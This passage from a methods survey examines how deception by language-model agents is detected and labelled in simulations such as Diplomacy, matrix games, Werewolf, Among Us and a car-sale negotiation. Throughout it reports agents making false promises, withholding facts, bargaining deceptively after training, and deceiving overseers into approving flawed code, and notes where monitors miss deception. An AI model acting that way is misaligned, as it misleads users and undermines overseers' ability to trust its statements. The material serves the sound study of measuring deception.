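Such a rule would still find little, because the agents' low honesty scores came mostly from misleading truths and withheld information, rarely from outright lies. Miceli-Barone and colleagues therefore learn more from a language-model judge that can see both reservation prices than they would from a fixed comparison. They also trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its profit while bargaining against itself. After this training, the judge scored the seller 0.24 to 0.43 points lower for honesty on the 0–4 scale in trials where neither side knew the other's limit. But in the example they reproduce, the agents' messages were nearly the same bland pleasantries as before training and only the offers had become more aggressive, so a rule that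 checks claims would have nothing to check.

### Promises against actions in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power. They negotiate privately in pairs and then submit their orders simultaneously. The orders are exact and logged, so promises about moves should be easy to check. In 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues built a detector to check such promises and compare human players with Cicero, an AI player that Meta released in 2022. The language technology is now dated, but they published the detector's errors in useful detail.

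To extract promises, they used abstract meaning representation, a notation that turns a sentence into a graph of who does what. Annotators labelled 8,878 utterances from human games and gave 4,412 an empty graph because those contained no intended move. Of the remainder, only 598 contained full information about a move. The others left out details such as the unit, its location or, in 562 agreements, the thing agreed to. Players can see the map and remember the conversation, so they have little reason to state every detail.

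Wongkamjan and colleagues then trained a parser to produce these graphs. They scored it with SMATCH, which measures from 0 to 100 how much a parser's graph overlaps with a human's. The original general-purpose parser scored 22.8. Training on Diplomacy messages raised this to 61.9, and giving the parser each message's sender and recipient raised it to 64.6. Encoding that information separately added 0.8. Replacing pronouns with country names and abbreviations with full place names brought the final score to 66.6. A good deal of each graph could therefore still be wrong.

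The comparison itself is very simple. Let *a* be an action that one player promises another, and let *A* be the set of orders that the promising player finally submits. Then:

BC(*a*, *A*) = 1 if *a* ∉ *A*, and 0 otherwise.

BC stands for "broken commitment". If Germany agrees to move a fleet to Sweden but orders it to Norway, the promised move is missing from Germany's orders and BC is 1. Agreeing to another player's proposal counts as a promise. The formula uses orders, not their results, so a player who orders a promised move has not broken the promise if the move is blocked.

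Wongkamjan and colleagues compared the detector's output with expert judgements on 4,792 messages.

| | Detector: broken commitment | Detector: no broken commitment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts: lie | 20 | 8 |
| Experts: not a lie | 19 | 4,745 |

The detector found 20 of the 28 lies, a recall of 0.71 and a miss rate of 29%. With only 28 cases, this is a rough estimate, and the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.85. The detector wrongly flagged just 0.4% of honest messages, but lies were so rare that only 20 of its 39 alerts were correct, a precision of 0.51. It labelled 4,765 messages correctly, one more than if it had labelled every message honest.

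These figures measure agreement with the experts, not with the players. The players also marked their own lies, but in a sample of 1,611 messages, they and the experts agreed on only three lies.

The errors also affect Wongkamjan and colleagues' conclusion that humans are more deceptive than Cicero. Their detector found broken commitments in 1.5% of the messages people sent each other, but in only 0.76% of those Cicero sent to people. The gap is about twice the overall false-flag rate, and they did not report error rates separately for human and Cicero messages. If the parser misread human messages more often than Cicero's, some of the gap would come from parser errors. The conclusion may well be right, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

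### Parsing errors and errors of definition

Some of the detector's errors occur because the parser misreads a message. In one exchange, Turkey asked Italy to retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy said it would do so if it was dislodged from Serbia. The parser took this as a promise to move to Serbia. Italy was already there and gave no such order, so the detector reported a broken commitment. Short replies such as "Sure" also caused errors, because the parser sometimes made up a move that the player had supposedly agreed to.

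A better parser would correct Italy's destination, but the comparison would also have to change because the formula doesn't account for the condition. If Italy had kept its army in Serbia because nobody dislodged it, its orders would not include the promised retreat and BC would still be 1.

The detector also looks back only one message. In one long conversation, France and Germany agreed to keep their border clear of troops, and Germany then moved into the Ruhr. The detector missed the broken promise because the agreement was spread over several turns. A system that processes whole conversations could in principle identify the agreement.

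Even if the program interpreted every message correctly, it would still make other mistakes. When Turkey proposed an alliance, the player controlling Italy deceptively replied, "Of course!" The reply promises no particular move, so the program has nothing to check against Italy's orders. Wongkamjan and colleagues say that people often lie about relationships in this way.

The detector makes the opposite mistake when a player changes plans. An English player told Germany that it was holding London and marked the message as truthful, but its army then moved to Edinburgh. The formula correctly detects a broken commitment, but the message was not deceptive if the player meant it at the time. The truthful mark is some evidence that it did, though a player could mark a message carelessly.

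*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 17,289 messages from twelve human games, in which players had marked 842 of their own messages as lies. A keyword search suggested that only 286 of these lies, about a third, concerned moves, which gives a rough idea of how much improved parsing can achieve. The paper's system, CTRL-D, also parses proposals from messages, but it does not wait for the final orders. To judge whether an offer looks too good to be true, it uses Cicero's estimates of future rewards to calculate how much the listener would gain if the speaker kept its word, how much the listener would lose if the speaker broke it, and how much the speaker would gain from the deception. A trained classifier combines these numbers with the text of the message.

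On 1,000 messages containing 80 lies, CTRL-D had a precision of 0.95 but a recall of only 0.238, catching 19 lies and missing 61. Of the missed lies, 41 contained no parseable proposal. Correcting the parses of the other 20 by hand let CTRL-D catch five more, which raised recall to 0.300, but it still missed the remaining 15. CTRL-D is not a pure rule, so the exact split would differ for the 2024 detector. But any rule that needs a parseable proposal could have caught at most 39 of these 80 lies.

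Another method compared each message with the orders that Cicero predicted for the speaker. A small Llama model flagged a message if at least as many of the predicted orders conflicted with it as agreed with it. This had a precision of 0.147 and a recall of 0.065. A player usually has several sensible moves, so a promise that differs from the predicted orders is poor evidence of a lie. The action rule needs the player's actual orders, so it is more useful for labelling old transcripts than for warning someone during a game.

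### Announcements and private plans in matrix games

Experimenters can avoid most parsing errors by controlling how agents reply. In *Lying to Win* (2026), a model secretly chooses an object from a short list and answers yes-or-no questions about it in a strict format that a program can read. Matrix games restrict agents further, since each player picks from a small set of actions with known payoffs and announces a choice from the same set. A program can then compare the announcement with the action exactly, so any disagreement about the labels must come from the definition of deception.

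*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* tested nine models in six such games, each played once. The experimenters assigned the announcements, and the prompt told each model what it had "publicly announced". The models' actions differed from these announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, and the paper counts all of these as lies. But departing from an announcement that someone else chose doesn't show that a model meant to mislead anyone. Some departures were also generous, as in a fishing game where the lake collapses if the group catches too much, and models often took fewer fish than announced in order to save it. The 56.6% is a reasonable measure of how little an announcement affects what these models do, but a poor estimate of how often they lie.

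The follow-up study, *When Agents Lie*, let agents write their own announcements and recorded a private plan beforehand, so the action rule and the private-message rule can be compared on the same turns. The table gives the results for groups of five GPT-5.2 agents in two games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer gets nothing and everyone else gets $1, but each player loses $5 if nobody volunteers. In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally. Each does better by ordering the expensive dish, but all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one.

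| Announcement and plan | Announcement and action | Volunteer's Dilemma | Diner's Dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match | Match | 52.4% | 3.3% |
| Match | Differ | 27.9% | 0.1% |
| Differ | Match | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Differ | Differ | 1.3% | 96.6% |

In the Diner's Dilemma, the two rules almost always give the same label. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, the action rule flags 29.2% of turns and the private-message rule flags 19.7%, but both flag only 1.3%. If the private plan is the correct standard, the action rule misses 93% of deceptive turns and wrongly flags 35% of honest ones in this game, but misses none in the Diner's Dilemma. The model and the rule are the same in both games, so a rule's error rates in one game don't necessarily hold in another.

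Comparing announcements with private plans can also mislabel honest agents. Agents wrote their plans before hearing from anyone, then announced in turn after reading the earlier announcements. Suppose an agent plans to volunteer, hears another agent offer first, announces that it will not volunteer and then does not. It has been honest throughout, but its announcement differs from its plan, and the paper classes this pattern as "intended deceptive". Some of the 18.4% may be honest cases like this. A fairer test would compare what the agent planned to do with what it planned to say, since the planning prompt asks about both.

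The evidence of deception is much stronger when an agent privately plans to say one thing and do another, and then does so. The announcement prompt shows the agent its own plan, so the agent cannot have forgotten it. The plans are still self-reported, so they have the same limits as any chain of thought.

Whether a false announcement is deceptive also depends on how the players understand announcements. *When Agents Lie* had different models play the Diner's Dilemma together. A single Llama 4 Maverick agent, announcing first among four GPT-5.2 agents, earned an average of 0.82 per round, while the others earned 2.37. Among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced it, but they ordered the expensive dish whatever Llama announced. The paper concludes that Llama treats announcements as binding, while GPT-5.2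 and Claude treat them as cheap talk, meaning messages that don't bind the sender or directly affect payoffs.

That description fits how Llama responds to other agents' announcements better than how it treats its own. In all-Llama groups, it broke 98.4% of its announcements in this game, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one.

If every player treats announcements as cheap talk, a false one may mislead nobody, much as Carson's cynical negotiators do not vouch for their figures. If Llama is playing, the same announcement can change what another player orders. The action rule gives the same label in both cases. This is plainly wrong if the label concerns effect, but if it concerns intent, whether the rule is right depends on what the speaker expected. In the first round, the prompts did not tell agents which models they were facing, so GPT-5.2 could not have been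 aiming its announcement at a trusting player. It might have been doing so in later rounds, after seeing how the others responded.

### Labels based on the speaker's role

Labelling statements by the speaker's role requires no extraction or comparison, so it is quick and cannot fail at parsing. But it is accurate only if players in deceptive roles always deceive, which is hardly ever the case, because werewolves and impostors also tell the truth to gain trust.

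Suppose two werewolves make 20 statements between them, of which eight are deceptive, and five villagers make 50, of which two are deceptive bluffs. The role label marks all 20 of the werewolves' statements as deceptive, so 12 of its flags are wrong, and it misses both bluffs. Its miss rate is 2 out of 10, and its false-flag rate is 12 out of 60. Both rates are 20%, but the errors are split by role, with all the false flags on werewolves' statements and all the misses on villagers'.

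In *WOLF* (2025), a Werewolf benchmark, the speaker privately labels each of its own statements. The label "none" marks a truthful statement with no deceptive intent, so the benchmark can record when a werewolf is being honest. Another label covers omission, which a comparison with recorded facts cannot detect. The labels are reliable only if the agent reports its own intentions accurately.

### The rules applied to the car seller

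The table shows three of the rules applied to the car seller's six statements, assuming that the researcher treats "seller with hidden faults" as a deceptive role. A dash means the rule has nothing to compare.

| Statement | Recorded fact | Later action | Role | Deceptive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. £950 floor | Flagged | Flagged only if the seller later accepts less | Flagged | Probably |
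| 2. Brakes | Flagged | – | Flagged | Probably |
| 3. One owner | – | – | Flagged | Cannot be known |
| 4. Mileage | Flagged | – | Flagged | No |
| 5. Hold until Friday | – | Flagged | Flagged | Cannot be known |
| 6. Inspection | Honest | – | Flagged | Probably |

The record rule correctly flags the statements about the floor and the brakes, wrongly flags the one about the mileage, and misses the deceptive answer about the inspection. The role label correctly flags the inspection answer, but only because it flags everything.

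The case includes no private messages from the seller, but they could have helped to classify two of the statements. A note reading "68,000 miles, good selling point" would match the public claim, so the private-message rule would correctly leave the mistake unflagged. A note reading "promise to hold it, but take any good offer" would show that the promise about Friday was deceptive, which the action alone cannot show. Without a note, the rule cannot be applied to either statement. The rule would probably miss the inspection answer even with a note. If the seller wrote "the brakes are faulty, so mention the inspection instead", that would be excellent evidence of deception, but it does not contradict the statement that the car passed in March, so a program looking for contradictions would not flag it.

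### What better parsing can fix

Few of these errors are random, meaning equally likely to affect any statement of the same true class. A mistyped log entry might be random if it was equally likely in any field, and some of the variation when a language model extracts the same claim differently on different attempts might be random too. Most parsing errors are systematic because they depend on how the speaker wrote. The Diplomacy parser had particular trouble with conditions and one-word agreements, so players who use them often would receive more false flags.

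Parsing errors can be reduced. A current language model should handle "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged" far better than the 2024 parser did, and strict reply formats remove much of the problem in new experiments. The remaining errors are almost entirely systematic. Honest mistakes cause false flags where records are easy to misread, and changed plans cause them in games where agents learn something between speaking and acting. Missed deception mostly involves alliances, omissions or subjects that the simulation does not record.

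Better logging would help with some of these cases. If the game master stores more facts, fewer claims go unchecked. If agents write down their plans just before they speak, a researcher has a better chance of telling a changed mind from a false promise. But no record contradicts the inspection answer, so someone has to read the conversation and judge what the buyer would conclude.

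## Game-master annotation of statements

A labeller that reads the car sale as a conversation could catch the answer about the inspection if it also knew about the brakes. The game master is a natural choice because it already has every player's private information. But its normal work doesn't include judging honesty, and some features of that work can lead to wrong labels.

### What the game master does in Concordia

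Suppose the car sale ran in Concordia and the buyer wrote "I test the brakes". In the design by Vezhnevets and colleagues, the game master must then decide the current state of the world, the event that results from the attempt, what each player observes, and how the grounded variables change. It might decide that the pedal feels soft, record that as an event and tell the buyer. If the seller has gone indoors, it tells the seller nothing. If the buyer later pays, ordinary Python code updates how much money each player has.

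A language model writes the event:

*e*ₜ ~ *p*( · | *f*(*z*ₜ), *a*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is the attempted action, *z*ₜ is the game master's current description of the world, and *f* turns that description into a prompt. The symbol ~ means that the model samples the event *e*ₜ from a probability distribution, so the same action could have a different result in another run. The event then goes into the game master's memory and influences what it writes next.

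The game master also controls what each player learns. For example, the module that tracks locations can tell a player where it is without revealing where anyone else is. A log of these observations is useful for annotation because it shows what a speaker had been told. But the game master receives only the action a player describes, not the plans and memories stored in the player's own modules. Unless the experimenter supplies that private text, the game master has to infer the player's beliefs and intent.

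Designers can let the game master create whatever its language model comes up with or hold it close to hard-coded rules (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025, *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*). *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) takes the strict approach and keeps every change within the procedure of a laboratory experiment. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on cooperation between agents in which the game master also calculated the players' scores, but none of these duties includes judging whether a player was honest.

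### From a statement to a stored label

An experimenter who wants deception labels therefore has to add a step, either during the game or afterwards. It goes roughly like this:

1. Give the annotator the statement and whatever else it may see, such as the earlier conversation, the speaker's private information or the full state of the game.
2. Ask it a fixed question about the statement.
3. Have it answer on a fixed scale, which may be yes or no, a set of categories or a number.
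4. If the answer is a number, compare it with a threshold to get a label.
5. Store the label with the raw answer and a copy of the evidence.

Which statements are labelled deceptive depends on the question the annotator is given. The monitor built by Coffey and colleagues has to decide whether a seller's message conceals or contradicts important private information. A seller that changes the subject when the buyer asks about the transmission would therefore count as deceptive, but it would not if the monitor had to look only for false claims.

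The threshold determines which doubtful statements are flagged. If an annotator scores the car seller's claim about the brakes at 0.95 and its answer about the inspection at 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 flags both statements and a threshold of 0.8 flags only the claim about the brakes. Raising the threshold lowers the false-flag rate but raises the miss rate. An experimenter who keeps the raw scores can change the threshold without repeating the annotation.

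Labels made during a game should stay hidden from the players. Coffey and colleagues passed their monitor's alerts to the buyer to test whether they would help, and in one pairing of models the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from about 8% to 41%. In a dataset meant for testing detectors, though, such alerts would be a problem, because every later message would partly be a response to them.

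### Labellers with other information

| Labeller | Speaker's private information | Other players' private information | Speaker's private reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game master | Yes | Yes | Only if the experimenter supplies it |
| Judge with the public transcript | No | No | No |
| Another player | No | Its own only | No |
| The speaker | Yes | No | Yes |

A judge can have the relevant private information without running the game. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), agents receive private signals, trade in a market and post public comments. Gemini 3 Flash, which the paper calls a judge, does not run the market. It compares each comment with the speaker's signal and decides whether the comment reveals the signal, withholds it or states the opposite.

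Another player has much less information for judging a statement. In *WOLF*, four villagers, two werewolves, a Seer and a Doctor (who can protect one player each night) play Werewolf. A fixed program runs the game but does not judge honesty. The speaker labels its own statement and records its confidence in the label and its reason for choosing it. Every other player judges the same statement and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 1. The benchmark treats the speaker's label as correct and marks the other players' judgments against it.

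Over 100 games, 71–73% of the other players' accusations were correct by this standard. Random accusations would have been right about 69% of the time, because speakers called 69.4% of all statements deceptive. The suspicion scores had Brier scores (the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better) between 0.26 and 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 a player would have scored by always answering 0.5.

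The speakers' own labels are doubtful too. Villagers labelled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive (71%), and werewolves 56 of 74 (76%). *WOLF* explains that villagers often admitted to hedging or cautious omissions, so they seem to have defined deception very broadly. The paper's totals also conflict. The abstract gives 7,320 statements and says that werewolves deceived in 31% of turns, while the breakdown by role covers 324 statements and the breakdown by type covers 710. I would not use any of these figures to estimate how often models deceive.

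Coffey and colleagues used Qwen3.5 2B as a monitor. It read the seller's latest message and also its private reasoning, which a Concordia game master normally lacks, then returned a yes-or-no verdict with a short explanation. It kept no memory of earlier turns. Across 100 negotiations, it flagged 179 deceptions by a Qwen 2B seller that faced a copy of itself and 83 by the much larger Qwen 235B in the same arrangement.

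The manual audit upheld 13 of 20 alerts for the small seller and 18 of 20 for the large one. If those rates hold for all the alerts, the counts fall to about 116 and 75, so false alerts would explain more than half of the gap between the sellers. Coffey and colleagues suspect that the monitor also missed more deception by the larger model, whose reasoning was longer and more intricate, but they did not measure this. They also did the audit themselves and did not check how closely two auditors would agree.

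In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026), Llama 3.2 agents played 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us. Gemini then labelled their statements as falsification (stating something false), concealment (leaving out relevant facts), equivocation (vague or noncommittal language) or text it could not interpret. On a sample of 50 utterances, its labels matched human labels 86% of the time. It labelled 91.2% of deceptive utterances as equivocation and 2.2% as falsification, and Milkowski and Weninger conclude that the agents preferred ambiguity to outright lies.

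That conclusion depends on what information Gemini had and which labels it could choose. In one of the paper's examples of falsification, an impostor claims to have been in Medbay when it was in Electrical. Recognising this as false requires a record of the players' movements, which Milkowski and Weninger do not mention giving Gemini. Without one, Gemini would miss most false alibis. The listed categories also include none for honest statements. Unless the prompt, which is in an online appendix, added one, Gemini would have had to label innocent vague remarks as equivocation. In a separate pass, it classed about 98% of all utterances as directives, such as a suggestion to check a room together, and many of those were probably harmless.

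Even a perfect judge of messages would miss an agent that deceives by staying quiet. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues put GPT-5.4 agents in a resource-gathering simulation with free-form communication and prompts that did not mention deception or strategy. As Shi (2026) explains in *The Structure of Deception*, an algorithm labelled each message by checking it against a log of discoveries, which was treated as the truth, and a separate language-model judge decided whether deception was premeditated. In 61–93% of the premeditated rounds, the agents had planned to withhold something, so no message was deceptive. Agents in *When Agents Lie* could not deceive by saying nothing, because they had to announce an action every round.

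An annotator could instead judge whole rounds by asking whether the agent held back something that mattered, but agents leave most things unsaid anyway. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player strategy game, players that build a nuclear silo mention anything nuclear in the accompanying message only 14% of the time. Players announce only about 41% of their production in general, so silence is about one and a half times as common for silos (86% against 59%). This is some evidence of concealment across many games but weak evidence about any single turn, and *Age of LLM* is cautious about calling the silence strategic.

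None of these deception studies describes its labeller as a game master, so they are only indirect evidence of how well a game master would label statements. But they show several errors that a game master could make, and its wider knowledge would make some of them more likely.

### When the annotator knows too much

An annotator that knows a player is an impostor may flag everything the player says. Its labels then give no more information than the player's role, and they cost more to produce. Coffey and colleagues reproduce one verdict that flags a message because it "contradicts the known fact that the seller is hiding a known defect". The verdict was right, since the seller had claimed that the car had no mechanical issues. But the seller was hiding the defect throughout, so an annotator could use the same reason to flag an honest remark about the mileage.

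Experimenters can hide the speaker's role from the annotator and supply only the facts that bear on the statement. This doesn't work for statements like "I'm a villager", which can't be checked without knowing the role. The facts also often reveal the role. For example, if the speaker killed someone, they must be an impostor. Hiding the role also removes evidence of motive. A less drastic check is to show the annotator the same statement under two different roles and count how often the label changes, using only statements whose truth doesn't depend on the role.

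A game master also has access to facts that the speaker lacks. As with the Seer's outdated report, the remedy is to judge the statement by what the speaker had observed, and Concordia's records make that fairly easy. However, a Concordia agent's whole memory is too long for a prompt, so the agent retrieves only part of it each time it acts. A fact it observed earlier may not have been available when it spoke, so the exact prompt behind the statement is better evidence than a list of past observations. An annotator limited to either record cannot check some claims or judge whether they misled the listener.

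Hindsight causes a similar problem. In *WOLF*, players' average suspicion of the Doctor was 62.1% when its protection had failed and 54.3% when it had worked. A failed protection is not evidence of dishonesty, though part of the difference may come from the Doctor speaking more defensively after one. A game master that labels a finished game has access to the outcome, including the car seller's broken promise.

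Labelling each statement before the next turn avoids this, but it discards useful evidence from later turns. If the seller had sold the car to someone else a minute after promising to hold it, the promise would look false from the start. The experimenter could label each statement twice, once when it is made and again at the end of the game, but that doubles the work, and somebody still has to choose between the labels when they differ.

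A language-model game master can invent the fact it uses to judge a statement. For example, it might decide that the car had three owners only after the seller has said it had one. Labelling the seller's claim a lie would be a mistake, because the number of owners had not been set when the seller spoke. The model may well invent a history that matches the claim instead, since the claim is already in the conversation, and a baseless claim would then look like an honest report.

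One remedy is to decide the important facts before the game starts. This gives up some of the freedom that makes a language-model game master attractive, and no designer can foresee everything a buyer might ask. Another is to log when each fact first appears and judge only later statements against it, but this leaves more statements without a label.

### Mistakes, wording and shared blind spots

An annotator with the right facts can still mistake confusion for deceit. Coffey and colleagues' monitor was least accurate on their smallest seller, which sometimes lost track of its role or wrote incoherently. The results from Shi and colleagues raise the same doubt on a larger scale. In their study, 28.65% of messages from agents with fully aligned goals were labelled deceptive, compared with 21.65% for competing agents, and the aligned agents had more than four times as many rounds of impulsive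 deception as premeditated deception. Agents that want the same thing have little obvious reason to mislead each other, so some of those messages may be errors. But fabrication rose two- to sevenfold from early to late rounds as the settlement's resources ran down. Carelessness would not obviously produce that rise, though longer conversations might also cause more errors.

The annotator should at least be able to answer "mistake" or "cannot tell". It could also be required to cite evidence that the speaker knew the truth, as KnownLieBench's judge has to quote the false claim. These changes should reduce false flags, but they would also miss deception when the speaker leaves no evidence of what it knew. The statements left unlabelled will tend to be the difficult ones, so the remaining dataset will look easier than real conversations.

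Vezhnevets and colleagues warn that language models are often sensitive to the wording of a prompt, and recommend asking questions in several ways. An experimenter could reword the annotation question and see which labels change. Labels can also vary between runs even with the same wording. When Milkowski and Weninger ran their deception classifier three times, 87.2% of utterances got the same label each time, compared with only 40.9% for their speech-act classifier.

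Extra wordings and runs multiply the amount of annotation needed, and a majority vote won't correct a vague definition that every version of the question shares. The villagers in *WOLF* would probably have called far fewer of their own statements deceptive if the instructions had said that ordinary caution didn't count. But a narrower definition would miss some deliberate omissions that look like caution.

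Repetition also helps little when the annotator and the speaker are the same model. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Gemma 2 generates the language-model output for both the players and the game master. That study does not label deception, but if the game master in a similar simulation did, Gemma would be judging its own statements. If the model is wrong about how brakes work, it may state the error as the seller and accept it as the annotator. It may also rate its own excuses as unusually plausible. Coffey and colleagues used Qwen 2B as both the monitor and one of the sellers, and because they audited only alerts, they could not have found deception that the monitor missed for this reason.

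Using an annotator model from a different developer reduces this risk, although models from different developers are trained on much of the same text. Changing the annotator can also change many of the labels. Labels from Gemini and ChatGPT matched on only 64% of the 50 Among Us utterances, and people would have to read the other utterances to decide which labels were right.

### The car seller's statements with and without limits

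Suppose an unrestricted annotator labels the six statements after the sale, using all the game master's information. By then, the game master has written that the car had three previous owners. The experimenter has told this annotator that the seller is hiding faults and has asked it for a yes-or-no answer. A restricted annotator sees only the seller's private information and the conversation up to each statement. The experimenter doesn't tell it to expect deception, and it may answer "cannot tell". The table shows the labels each annotator would probably give. Both the table and the case are made up for illustration.

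| Statement | Unrestricted annotator | Restricted annotator | Deceptive? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. £950 floor | Deceptive | Deceptive | Probably |
| 2. Brakes | Deceptive | Deceptive | Probably |
| 3. One owner | Deceptive | Cannot tell | Cannot be known |
| 4. Mileage | Deceptive | Deceptive or cannot tell | No |
| 5. Hold until Friday | Deceptive | Cannot tell | Cannot be known |
| 6. Inspection | Deceptive | Deceptive | Probably |

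The unrestricted annotator flags all six statements, so it does no better than the role label. Restricting the annotator removes the unjustified labels on the owner and the promise, but leaves two of the six statements without a usable label. The annotator could also label the £950 floor honest if the instructions exempt ordinary haggling.

The restricted annotator is most useful for the inspection answer, which the record rule missed. It needs the earlier conversation to see that the buyer asked about faults, that the seller's information included one, and that the seller avoided mentioning it. An annotator given only "It passed inspection in March" and the seller's records might well accept the statement because it is true.

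The limits don't resolve the mileage case, because the seller's information included the correct figure from the start. To tell that mistake from a lie, the annotator would still need the seller's private reasoning or a check of its beliefs before the sale.

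## How far the labels agree and how to estimate their errors

The table shows the labels for the car seller's six statements. The rule-based detector applies both the record rule and the action rule, and labels a statement honest if neither rule has anything to compare. The game master has two sets of labels, one without the limits described in the previous section and one with them.

| Statement | Rule-based detector | Game master, unrestricted | Game master, restricted | Deceptive? |
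| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. £950 floor | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive | Probably |
| 2. Brakes | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive | Probably |
| 3. One owner | Honest | Deceptive | Cannot tell | Cannot be known |
| 4. Mileage | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive or cannot tell | No |
| 5. Hold until Friday | Deceptive | Deceptive | Cannot tell | Cannot be known |
| 6. Inspection | Honest | Deceptive | Deceptive | Probably |

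The rule has no record of previous owners to check, so it labels that statement "honest" only by default. The unrestricted game master relies on a history it wrote after the seller spoke. Neither has evidence of what the seller believed, so the restricted game master is right not to choose.

The rule and the unrestricted game master agree about the promise because both rely on Thursday's sale. The restricted game master judged the promise before the sale happened. For the inspection, both game masters consider the buyer's question and the omitted fault. The rule uses neither, and the game masters' labels are probably right.

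All three labellers may wrongly call the stated mileage deceptive, because they check it against the same record and cannot see that the seller misread it. Agreement between labellers who rely on the same record is therefore weak evidence that their labels are correct.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of statements that two labellers label the same way. The rule and the unrestricted game master agree on four of the six statements, or 67%. But this game master flags every statement, so agreement would be 67% whichever four the rule flagged.

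Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each labeller kept its own flag rate but placed its flags independently of the other's. If the two flag rates are *a* and *b*, then *p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the car sale, *a* is 4/6 and *b* is 1, so *p*ₑ is 67%, the same as *p*ₒ, and kappa is 0.

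Raw agreement looks high whenever deception is rare. Suppose two labellers each flag 50 out of 1,000 statements, but only 10 of the statements they flag are the same. They also agree on the 910 statements that neither flags, so their raw agreement is 92%. Chance alone would give 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.16.

### The lack of a direct comparison

No published study appears to have used both a rule-based detector and a game master to label the same transcripts. Sims's 2025 software project on deception among negotiating agents lists a ground-truth detector and game-master components, so it may have the parts needed for such a study.

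The nearest substitute is a comparison in *Should I Trust You?*, where Wongkamjan and colleagues tested two ways of using the same small Llama model on Diplomacy messages. The first was the method described earlier, which counts conflicts between a message and the orders that Cicero predicted for its sender. The second gave the model the board position, the message and the predicted orders, and asked whether the message was deceptive.

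Asked the open question, the model flagged 45.5% of the 1,000 messages. It caught 55% of the 80 lies, but its precision was 0.095, barely above the 0.08 expected from random flagging. The counting method was somewhat more precise, but it flagged only about 3% of messages and caught very few lies. These results are weak evidence of how well a game master would label lies, because a game master would be a larger model today and would know the sender's private information and actual orders.

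### Diplomacy players' labels for their own messages

The speaker can also supply the label. In *It Takes Two to Lie*, Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) collected the Diplomacy messages that later studies reused. Players sent messages through a chat bot, which forwarded each one only after the sender had marked it as truthful or a lie. The recipient then marked whether they believed it.

These labels record what the player intended when sending the message. A sincere promise stays marked as truthful even if the player later changes plans. Players can also mark lies that no order will ever contradict, such as feigned friendship.

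Players' labels for their own messages still have weaknesses. Players could mark a message only as truth or lie, and had to choose lie if it mixed the two. The definition of lying they were given covers saying what one knows to be false, so they may have differed over how to label true but misleading statements. A $10 bonus for the player whose admitted lies fooled others most often also gave players a reason to label doubtful messages as lies. Peskov and colleagues kept the bonus small and monitored the games, and found that no player marked more than about 20% of messages as lies.

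The paper's figures for 2,475 messages in its test set imply the following counts.

| | Recipient suspected a lie | Recipient believed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender marked a lie | 42 | 165 |
| Sender marked the truth | 124 | 2,144 |

Sender and recipient labels agree on 88.3% of messages. The paper describes this figure as the share of lies that people spot, but recipients caught only 42 of the 207 lies (20%). If they had believed every message, agreement would have been higher, at 91.6%. Kappa is low, at 0.16, which is unsurprising because a lie succeeds only when the recipient believes it.

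Lies about moves are even rarer. Wongkamjan and colleagues found 286 by keyword, under 1.7% of the 17,289 messages in the full set. Their keyword lists also covered feigned trust, excuses and withheld information, but more than half of the 842 lies matched none of the lists.

Suppose a promise-checking rule caught all 286 deceptive moves and never flagged a message wrongly. It would match the senders' labels on 96.8% of messages but miss two-thirds of the lies. A labeller that never flagged anything would match on 95.1%. The rule's kappa would be 0.49, which is at least low enough to suggest a problem.

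### Asking models whether they lied

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asks language models a similar question, but after the conversation. In three of the paper's environments, one agent seeks an overseer's approval for something the overseer has good reason to reject, such as code with a security flaw. The agent's prompt includes an instruction to use persuasion, deception or coercion, except in the baseline, where it has no instruction to influence the overseer.

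A language-model scorer then flags the agent's statements that the scenario's documents contradict, which is a version of the record rule. Separately, the researchers ask the agent whether it believed everything it stated, made statements it believed false, or is unsure.

The figures below compare the two sources using the published results. They leave out runs without a clear self-report, and the last two columns are calculated from the published shares.

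| Agent's instruction | Scorer found a false claim | Agent admitted a falsehood | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 3.5% | 0.8% | 97% | 0.27 |
| Persuade | 57% | 21% | 59% | 0.25 |
| Deceive | 79% | 67% | 86% | 0.65 |
| Coerce | 43% | 24% | 73% | 0.42 |

The baseline and persuasion runs have nearly the same kappa, but their raw agreement differs by 38 percentage points. False claims are rare in the baseline, so the two sources mostly agree that no false claim was made.

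Even the kappas overstate the agreement, because the self-reports are not independent of the scorer. In 2,768 runs, an agent admitted a falsehood but the scorer had found none. The researchers re-checked the statements the agent had listed and changed its self-report to "accurate" unless at least one was verifiably false, which changed 1,973 self-reports. This rule makes sense for counting verifiable falsehoods, but some of the changed reports may have been honest confessions to lies the scorer couldn't check.

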